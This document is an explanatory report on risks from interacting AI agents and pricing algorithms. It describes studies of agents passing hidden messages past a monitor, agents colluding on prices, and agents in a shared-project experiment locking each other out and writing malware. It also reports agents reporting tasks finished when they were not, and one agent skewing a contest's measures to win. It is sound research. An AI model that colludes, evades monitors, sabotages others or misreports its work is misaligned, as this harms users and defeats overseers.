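Hammond and colleagues sort failures among agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by training each further on a narrow set of examples. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and the other learned an Indian rule to pull over to the left. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulated street scenes. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40, although each copy followed the rule it had learned. Because the researchers deliberately taught the copies opposite rules, the failure rate shows only how bad a clash of conventions can get. The researchers expect miscoordination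 to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be made better for some of them without being made worse for the others. In GovSim, a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if together they take too much. Of the 15 language models tested, the best kept the resource going in only 54 per cent of runs. When one agent starts to take too much, others often respond by taking more themselves. Making agents more capable may not prevent this kind of failure, and Hammond and colleagues warn that it could make the outcome worse, since more capable agents are also better at pursuing their own interests.

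Collusion is unwanted cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete or to check one another. In one study, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model despite an equally capable monitor 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. Nobody had trained the models to do this. Collusion matters for AI safety because many developers plan to have one AI system supervise another, which works only if the two don't cooperate against the developer.

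### What a test of one agent can find

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The first two columns below follow their definitions, and the third is an inference from them.

| Risk factor | How it leads to harm | What a test of one agent can find |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another doesn't, so they bargain badly or deceive each other | Whether the agent lies, or believes lies |
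| Network effects | A small change in one agent or one connection changes how the whole group behaves | Almost nothing |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents with undesirable habits | The habits, but not the pressure behind them |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in feedback loops | Almost nothing |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help both sides | Whether the agent keeps its own promises |
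| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into a group with new abilities or goals | Almost nothing |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers target several agents, or use several at once | Whether the agent resists a malicious message |

Network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency arise only when agents interact, so a tester has to run several agents together to see them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its components.

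A tester can learn something about the other four factors by giving one agent scripted partners. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one such test, in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while its smaller Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

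Anthropic then ran a test in which four agents had to make a decision, such as whom to hire, with the facts divided among them. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. An agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 runs, and groups of other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent. Someone who had tested only single agents would have expected all of these groups to do well.

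Most published tests of agent safety look at one agent at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 standard tests published between 2023 and March 2026. In nine of them, the danger comes from interaction between agents. Thirty-four use a sandbox, a closed environment with no real consequences, and just one uses live systems. Li and colleagues still rate the coverage of multi-agent risks as high compared with some other risks, but they caution that counting tests overstates how thoroughly the tests examine a risk.

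Developers' own safety reports contain even less. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), the reports that accompany new models contain only one multi-agent test, a simulated market called Vending Bench Arena, apart from some basic ones for Anthropic's Opus 5. Will Anderson works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published Hammond's report.

### Three agents, one software project

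Anthropic also studied what agents do when their instructions clash. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on the same program, and each was told to rewrite it in a different programming language from the others. None knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

Each model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. The models disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work, and disguised hostile code as a rival's. Anthropic describes some of their code as self-replicating malware.

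Anthropic sorted the runs by whether one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or time ran out while they were still fighting. Runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models mostly ended in a lockout or ran out of time. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. The more capable models weren't always peaceful throughout, and in some Mythos runs one agent locked the others out before reversing course.

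The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 suggests that better training of individual agents can prevent a lot of conflict, even when nothing else changes. But Anthropic changed all three agents at once. The one-actor test would replace only one, for instance by putting one Mythos 5 agent with two Opus 4.6 agents. A truce needs everyone's agreement, so if the other two went on fighting, the peaceful agent could only stand aside, lock them out or call for help.

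A truce may also leave some owners with less than they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest between their versions, which were written in different programming languages, and let the winner keep the project. In one run, the agent writing in Rust looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. No manager had approved the contest, though one might have been happy with a single working program.

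The experiment left out much of what would stop such a fight in a company, where somebody is usually in charge of a project and can limit who may change it. But Anthropic modelled it on behaviour it had seen in real use, and two agents from different companies may have no common manager to appeal to.

### Agents that make the same choice

Copies of a model tend to act alike even when they have many options. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

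Making the same choice is more serious when agents draw on a scarce resource than when two people pick the same file name. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity, and without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with up to 30 requests a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the two companies' choice between rushing and being careful, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. They also fixed prices in a simulated market.

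The damage came from many agents making the same choice at once, even though that choice might have been sensible for a single agent. No agent had to infect another. A tester who watched one agent send requests to an otherwise idle system would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Larger groups also struggled when they had a common goal. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together over 12 hours. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the finished code, and this share fell most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided that problem mainly because each agent kept largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. Giving the agents set roles, or a chief executive to assign the work, made little difference, and the games were bad whichever model built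 them.

### Two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*

Anthropic's agents worked in controlled experiments with a fixed task. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a less controlled setting, closer to the conditions in which people now use them. (Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, attracted 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks.) Each of the study's six agents had its own cloud computer, an email account, a long-term memory and broad freedom to run commands. Each also had an owner, but other people could contact it too. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally, tricked them or tried to break them.

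Shapira and colleagues document eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information, damaged the systems they ran on and wasted resources in endless loops. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Agents also picked up unsafe practices from one another and spread a libel.

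Errors compounded partly because the agents could act on them at once. A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a bad answer, whereas an agent with control of a computer may delete something before anyone reads its answer. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a job when they hadn't, which would have misled anyone who relied on the report. The agents also kept their memories and operating instructions in files that they reread at every step and could rewrite. A mistake in those files can affect everything the agent does later, and the agent can pass it on to others.

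Many of these failures needed only one agent and one malicious stranger, so a good test of a single agent could have caught them. The spread of bad practices is the evidence relevant to structural risk. The study shows that such spread can happen but not how often, because its researchers were looking for failures and reported representative cases. These included five in which attempts to cause trouble failed. In one of those, agents coordinated over a suspicious request, so contact between agents can help as well as harm. The agents were also less independent than the set-up might suggest, because people started most of their actions and the scheduling software often broke down.

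### Models from different developers

*Agents of Chaos* used models from two developers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. But the Kimi agents shared one chat server and the Claude agents another, so the study didn't test how the two models interact. In Anthropic's shared-project experiment, all three agents in a run were copies of one model.

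*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, is better suited to tests that mix different developers' models. Consumers' agents search for businesses, make enquiries, negotiate and pay, and the businesses' agents respond. Researchers can measure how much each side gains and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. They could measure the effect of mixing models by running the same market twice, first with one developer's model for the buyers and another's for the sellers, then with a single model for both.

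Until researchers run more of these comparisons, we have to judge separately for each type of failure how far the existing results carry over to groups of different models. Agents should conform less in such groups. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike because they will have different backgrounds and "won't all be Claudes", though still more alike than people would. Agents may also find it harder to cooperate secretly. In the study of hidden messages that Hammond and colleagues cite, models succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked, and copies of one model share a great deal of knowledge.

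Miscoordination could get worse. The two drivers in the ambulance test started as the same model, and a little extra training raised their failures from 2 in 40 to 31 in 40. Models from different developers differ in many more ways. Truces might also be harder to reach. Hammond and colleagues note that systems derived from the same model may find it easier to reason about each other, and that an agent facing a near-copy has a special reason to cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same decision. An agent facing an unrelated model can't assume that, so the 98 per cent rate of truces for Mythos 5 may be close to the best case.

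Training adds another difference. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026), OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to reach goals together. The article raises the question of whether such agents could be tricked into working against their users when they meet agents from elsewhere. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes a form of this training made its agents defer to each other in the attack on Hugging Face.

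Training agents to stand up for themselves can also make them mistreat others. Anthropic trained some Claude models to run businesses and resist hostile agents, and in Vending Bench Arena these models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. This behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Developers therefore have to choose how trusting to make their agents without knowing whose agents they will meet.

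### Do scrupulous agents lose ground?

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that good behaviour may put AI agents at a disadvantage. They picture a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next time, more captains may ignore the warning. AI agents mostly lack the norms, reputations and laws that restrain people, so agents with different values, or none, could outcompete well-behaved ones.

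Bariach and Law call training safe agents essential, and expect an environment with more safe agents to be safer overall. But they argue that it can't be enough, because some agents will always be badly aligned, and even a collection of aligned agents may not behave well as a group. They want people to work as seriously on the rules and incentives among agents as on the agents themselves.

Whether restrained agents lose out depends partly on who can punish cheating. Suppose agents trade in pairs, and each gains 3 if both are honest. An agent that cheats an honest partner gains 5, and the partner gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. Two strangers who meet only once are in another prisoner's dilemma, because each gains more by cheating, whatever the other does.

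Now let each deal be followed by another with probability d, and let each new partner know about earlier cheating with probability k. A partner that knows protects itself, so the cheat gets only 1. Partners are otherwise honest. An honest agent earns 3 in every deal, while a habitual cheat earns 5 in the first and an average of 5 − 4k in each later one. Adding up the expected deals, honesty pays at least as well when

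d × k ≥ ½.

If an agent always deals with the same partner, that partner knows about any past cheating (k = 1), and a 50 per cent chance of another deal is enough to make honesty the better strategy. Reputation has the same effect among strangers if enough of them hear about the cheating. When the chance of another deal is 95 per cent (d = 0.95), at least 53 per cent of new partners have to know.

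An AI agent may make thousands of deals, so d could be very high. But k could be low, because an owner can replace a cheating agent with a fresh copy under another name. Anthropic similarly observes that agents now enter markets with "no reputation to lose". A record attached to the owner would last longer, since a company can't change its legal identity as easily as it can copy software. On these assumptions, Bariach and Law are right about anonymous agents that trade with strangers, but much less so about agents that everyone can trace to a known company.

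The harm to whales in this example is harder to prevent than a dishonest trade. A cheated buyer can refuse to deal again, but the harm to whales is an externality, meaning it falls on someone outside the deal, and the traders' good reputation with each other doesn't prevent it. Restraint then depends on customers who care about the harm or an authority that punishes it.

Without either, a practice that is only slightly more profitable can spread quickly. Suppose the ten careless boats earn 10 per cent more on each trip than the others, and other captains copy them fast enough to raise the ratio of careless to careful boats by 10 per cent a trip. The careless boats would be half the fleet after about 23 trips. Owners of AI agents could copy a more profitable rival much faster than captains change their habits, because they only need to install different software. An expected fine larger than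 the extra profit would reverse the trend.

The contest over the software project shows a milder version of the problem. The agent that had skewed the measures in its own favour won, while the agents that accepted the result kept their word and got their users nothing they had asked for. An owner who saw this might ask for a less scrupulous agent next time. But owners also have reasons to avoid one, since an agent that lies to suppliers may lie to its owner, and the owner may have to answer for what it does. Experience with Opus 4.8 suggests that a developer can remove such habits if it wants to, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to cheat.

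## Can rival firms' pricing software raise prices without an agreement?

Pricing is one of the few areas where economists have measured the harm from interacting programs in a real market. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, for which more than a third of vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Pricing programs could arrive at tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

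### Two shops

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10. Every day, 100 customers each want one and will pay up to 20. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If the shops compete, each undercuts the other until the price is close to 10 and neither earns much. Together, they earn the most if both charge 20, in which case each sells 50 and earns 500 a day.

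A shop that cuts its price to 19 takes all 100 customers and earns 900. Whether the cut pays depends on what the other shop does next:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop stays at 20 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| It cuts to 19, and its rival stays at 20 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 2,700 |
| It cuts to 19, and its rival charges 10 on days 2 and 3 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Economists call the rival's response in the last row a punishment. Even one day of it is enough to make the price cut unprofitable, because the shop would have earned 1,000 over the two days at the old price. If both shops expect to be punished for a cut, neither makes one, and the price stays at 20 even though the owners have never spoken. This works only if each shop can see the other's price, can respond to it and cares about tomorrow's profit. Software makes it easier to see a rival's price and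 respond to it.

Either shop could end the arrangement by charging 11 every day, because its rival would have to match that price or lose every customer. Tacit collusion between two sellers is therefore not structural by the one-actor test, unlike a race among many AI developers. But neither shop has a reason to cut its price, since it would earn about 50 a day instead of 500 once its rival matched it.

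### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano and his co-authors tested whether simple programs could find such a strategy on their own. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price it could charge in each situation. In the main experiment, each of two sellers had 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices they had charged in the last period. The table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates only the entry for the price it has just charged:

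new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts (0.95 here). With α at 0.15, an estimate of 10 rises to 10.3 when the latest result implies a value of 12. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to test whether another price is better, and it does this less often over time. It has no built-in information about demand, its rival or collusion.

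The sellers' products differ a little, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some customers. Each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.9. The researchers measured the outcome by

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (maximum joint-pricing profit − competitive profit),

with all profits counted per seller. Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a monopolist that owned them both. It averaged between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation. In the settings that the researchers studied most closely, it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was rare among three sellers and almost unknown among four, though some later experiments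 found more of it.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let a pair of programs settle, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both resume their learned behaviour. The other program cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, it dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases prices returned to normal after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and typically reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent. After a small cut, both programs went even lower before they recovered, which makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were just drifting back.

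High prices can also come from programs that have learned badly. Earlier computer science work on Q-learning had found high prices even among programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival for undercutting them. Calvano and his co-authors doubt that this was collusion. Most of the extra profit disappeared when they removed their own programs' memory, and also when they made the programs give much less weight to future profits. In the settings they studied most closely, a program whose strategy had settled earned on average only 0.2 per cent less than it would have with the best possible reply to its rival. Customers pay the higher price in either case, but a firm would probably soon replace a program that priced badly, and it has no reason to replace one that colludes well.

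Punishment may not be necessary, though. *More on algorithmic culture*, a Language Log blog post, quotes a theoretical result in which two pricing strategies without explicit threats are best replies to each other and still lead to near-monopoly prices. A regulator who looked only for punishments would miss such a case.

A more practical objection is that these programs learn very slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, a pair took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that is about eight years. Prices start to rise much earlier, and trading in financial markets is far faster, although the model would need changes before it applied there. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but much of what a program learns with one rival is useless with another. When the researchers paired programs that had trained with different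 partners, Δ fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. When another competitor entered and left at random, Δ fell below 60 per cent, and a sizable share of price cuts became profitable. The simulations left out lasting changes in one seller's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was a betrayal or a response to cheaper supplies.

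The experiment with new partners is close to a one-actor test. Replacing one program with another of the same kind lowered prices only temporarily. A program that always charged 1.47 would lower prices more effectively, because the other seller's most profitable response would be to charge about 1.47 too.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for such an effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, or when, so they searched each station's price record for a structural break, an abrupt change in pricing that suggested software had taken over. Most of the breaks occurred around 2017, which makes it more plausible that they mark adoption of the software.

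A station might buy software because its local market is already changing, and that change could itself raise the station's margin (the gap between price and cost). The researchers therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station. A chain's headquarters is unlikely to decide because of competition around one station, so a rise in margins after its decision is better evidence that the software was responsible.

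Adopting the software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. If it had just helped managers judge demand, stations without nearby competitors should have gained too. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station adopted the software.

This is the pattern to expect from tacit collusion, since a single station that keeps undercutting can hold everyone's prices down. It is not proof, because a structural break might reflect a new pricing policy rather than new software, and a head office that buys software may change other things at the same time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article about the same research, also discusses collusion through a shared software supplier, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The article says only that adoption may have softened competition.

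Software can also keep prices high without learning anything as elaborate as Calvano's programs did. Suppose the two shops in the example are open 12 hours a day, and each has a program that matches any price cut within five minutes. A shop that cuts its price from 20 to 19 gets all the customers for five minutes, then half of them at the lower price for the rest of the day. It earns about 453 that day instead of 500, and 450 on each day after that, so a fixed rule that responds fast enough can remove the reason to compete on price.

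In a town with two petrol stations, either one could have kept margins down by not adopting the pricing software, so the harm there was not structural. Across the whole country, the harm is more structural, because a station that refuses the software gives up a higher margin and protects only the drivers in its own area, while stations elsewhere go on adopting it. A large chain could protect many more drivers by refusing, so how structural the national risk is depends partly on who owns the stations.

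### Language models as price-setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had AI agents built on GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of simulated market that Calvano and his co-authors used. These agents need no prior training in the market. Two agents set prices for 300 periods, and each could see both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

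Fish and her co-authors compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and total profits close to a monopolist's. A firm that wrote the first version could easily think it harmless.

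The agents' notes suggest that wanting to avoid a price war may have been part of the cause. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in them mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and had it choose prices again. In 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

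The evidence for punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning study. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the first version of the instructions tended to charge about 1 cent less in the next period. With the second version, it tended to charge about 0.2 cents less. That fits a strategy of reward and punishment, but such a mild response may not make undercutting unprofitable. In some runs with the first version, prices were above the monopoly level, where both sellers would have earned more by charging less. At least some of the high prices therefore look like poor pricing, although the researchers had tried to guard against this by choosing the model that priced best when it had no competitor.

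The main result held when Fish and colleagues added random noise, made demand unequal, gave the sellers different kinds of pricing agents, or used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The result matters more now that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing. But the study covers only simple markets over one fixed length of time. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in a different kind of market, where firms choose how much to produce. Firms run by language models even divided the products between them without communicating directly.

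Anthropic tried a similar pricing game in its August 2026 study of groups of agents. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

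The agents made an explicit agreement in their private messages, though no person had asked for one. The case where they had no message channel is harder to interpret. Anthropic counts it as collusion, but competing sellers of identical goods also charge identical prices. Collusion differs from competition in how far the price is above cost, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

In all of these games, a single agent that kept undercutting could probably have brought prices down. Swapping one AI pricing agent for another might change little, since the effect in the GPT-4 study persisted with a mixture of agents. The merchant also may not know that anything needs to change. When Fish and her co-authors asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not. Several merchants could ask the same question, get the same answer, and all end up charging too much in good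 faith.

### A law that looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements between companies that restrain competition. Calvano and his co-authors note that enforcers have been relatively lenient towards tacit collusion, partly because they thought people were bad at it and partly because it is hard to design a remedy. In the example, a shop charges 20 because it would lose money if it cut its price. A judge can order two owners to stop meeting, but it is much harder to order a shop to set its prices as if its rival would never respond.

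Pricing software also makes the evidence harder to find. Programs that collude through prices alone leave no messages, and their owners may not know what strategy the programs have learned. The Justice Department has signalled that ignorance won't count as compliance. Daniel Glad, an official in its antitrust division, said in a 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that a company needs someone who understands how its pricing technology works. That leaves open what a company has done wrong if its software has learned to match a rival's prices without contacting the rival.

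The best-known American case avoided this problem because the companies shared a supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage fed its models confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up, and landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings about the software. Fortune (2025) reported that landlords did not have to accept the recommendations.

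The government accused the landlords of agreeing to share their data, and it treated each landlord's licence with RealPage as an agreement to align prices. In a related filing against Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that users of the software understood it would probably align their pricing. By contrast, two petrol stations whose separate programs learn to match each other's prices have no licence, shared data or meetings that a prosecutor could cite as evidence of an agreement.

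The one-actor test also gives a different result for RealPage. If one landlord had stopped using the software, its competitors would still have been using one another's data to help set prices. If RealPage had stopped using that data and removed the guardrails, most of the alleged harm would have ended. By that measure the harm was not structural, which also made it easier to address, because one court order against RealPage could do so. There was a structural element, however. The government alleged that other software suppliers could not compete with RealPage unless they made similar deals with landlords, so if RealPage had reformed on its own, it might have lost business to a supplier that had not.

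RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. Data used to train the models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and North Carolina was still pursuing its own case, according to the Charlotte television station WSOC-TV. Several of the landlords have also settled, including Greystar, one of the country's largest, which agreed to pay a group of states $7 million.

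Because RealPage settled before trial, the case did not decide how far the law on agreements extends to pricing software. The settlement also still allows the software to use competitors' public prices. Calvano's programs and the GPT-4 agents needed only such prices and their own sales figures. If landlords switched to separate programs that each tracked advertised rents, the rules on confidential data would not stop those programs from learning to keep rents high.

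Calvano and his co-authors suggest one way to investigate such a case. A court can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulation of the industry, although it can't rerun a manager's decisions. An investigator could force one program to cut its price, as the researchers did, and see whether the others punished the cut. The test would have to include the programs of all the main sellers, because a program tested alone may not behave unusually.

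## How can one fault reach many companies at once?

Pricing programs harm customers by reacting to one another, sometimes over many months. A fault can reach many companies much faster. If they all rely on the faulty component, they may fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A fault may also spread when one company's reaction to a problem causes a problem for the next, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

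Common-cause failures become more likely when many companies use the same AI model, or models that make similar errors. Researchers call this monoculture, after the practice of planting only one crop, which lets a single disease destroy the whole harvest.

### Ten companies and one model

Suppose ten companies each run a hospital that uses AI to read scans, and each AI system has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month. If the systems have nothing in common, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten use the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance is 1 per cent.

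| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

When companies share a model, failures are rarer but affect more companies at once, and the average number of company failures stays the same. Sharing is worse overall if ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of one. For hospitals they probably would, because patients can go elsewhere when one hospital fails but have fewer alternatives when ten fail together.

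Real systems share some of their faults. If a tenth of each system's risk comes from something they all share, the chance that all ten fail together is about 0.1 per cent. This is lower than the 1 per cent risk with a single model, but still 10¹⁷ times the risk with independent systems. So a hospital that picks a different supplier gains less protection than it might expect if the suppliers all use the same training data, cloud company or testing contractor.

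As with RealPage, the risk is structural if we count only the customers, but not if we include the developer, which could protect all ten hospitals by fixing the fault. The developer can do little about the concentration, though, except turn customers away. If all ten hospitals moved to the same rival, they would be just as exposed.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

Monoculture can also do harm even when no system malfunctions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own manager or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either manager, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

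Say there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A manager ranks the best one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use (the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order), the average value of each firm's hire works out as follows:

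| | B uses its manager | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its manager** | A gets 62.1, B gets 62.1 | A gets 61.4, B gets 64.1 |
| **A uses the algorithm** | A gets 64.1, B gets 61.4 | A gets 61.9, B gets 61.9 |

The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both use the algorithm and end up slightly worse off on average than if both had kept to their managers. The firm that chooses first gains, since its average hire rises from 71.4 to 73.9. But the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 50 on average, instead of a second manager's independent choice, worth 52.7.

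Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this ranking model, however good the managers are, there is always an algorithm accurate enough that both firms want to use it, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. A much better algorithm would leave both firms better off. In another standard ranking model, a second opinion has no advantage.

The losses in their examples are also small. In one, the firms' hires are worth about 4 per cent less than with managers. In another, with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. A later paper by Robert Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), shows that if each firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the hires are still worth at least half as much as under the best possible combination of sources, for any number of firms and algorithms.

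They find this reassuring, but a guarantee of half leaves room for a large loss. The guarantee also assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens as an algorithm becomes more biased against good candidates, and disappears if there is no limit on the bias. So it gives the least protection when a popular algorithm has a serious fault.

### Rejected by everyone

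These models measure what the firms gain, but applicants have more to lose. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each consider the same ten excellent candidates and wrongly reject two. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If the three pairs don't overlap, everyone gets at least one offer. An audit of any single company would find the same 20 per cent error rate in both cases.

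*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure how much the failures of different systems overlap. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance.

Toups and colleagues made the same comparison for commercial systems that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others offered between 2020 and 2022. In one test, three systems misidentified 22, 26 and 47 per cent of recordings of spoken digits. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings. They all failed on 12.9 per cent, nearly five times as many. In all eleven datasets the researchers examined, the systems all failed together more often than chance would predict.

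Improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. When a system improved, only about 10 per cent of the errors it corrected were on cases that both the other systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected. In one year, Amazon's system for judging the tone of a text corrected 303 errors in a set of reviews, but none were on reviews that both its rivals got wrong.

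Models fail the same people partly because they share components. Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data usually failed more of the same people than models trained on separate samples did. The results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks). In tests on photographs, these models' failures overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch, perhaps because the foundation model's much broader training kept them from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

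People also make the same mistakes as one another. When Toups and colleagues compared AI systems with dermatologists on images of skin conditions, the doctors' results overlapped more than the systems' did. But only the systems' results overlapped more on darker skin than on lighter skin.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

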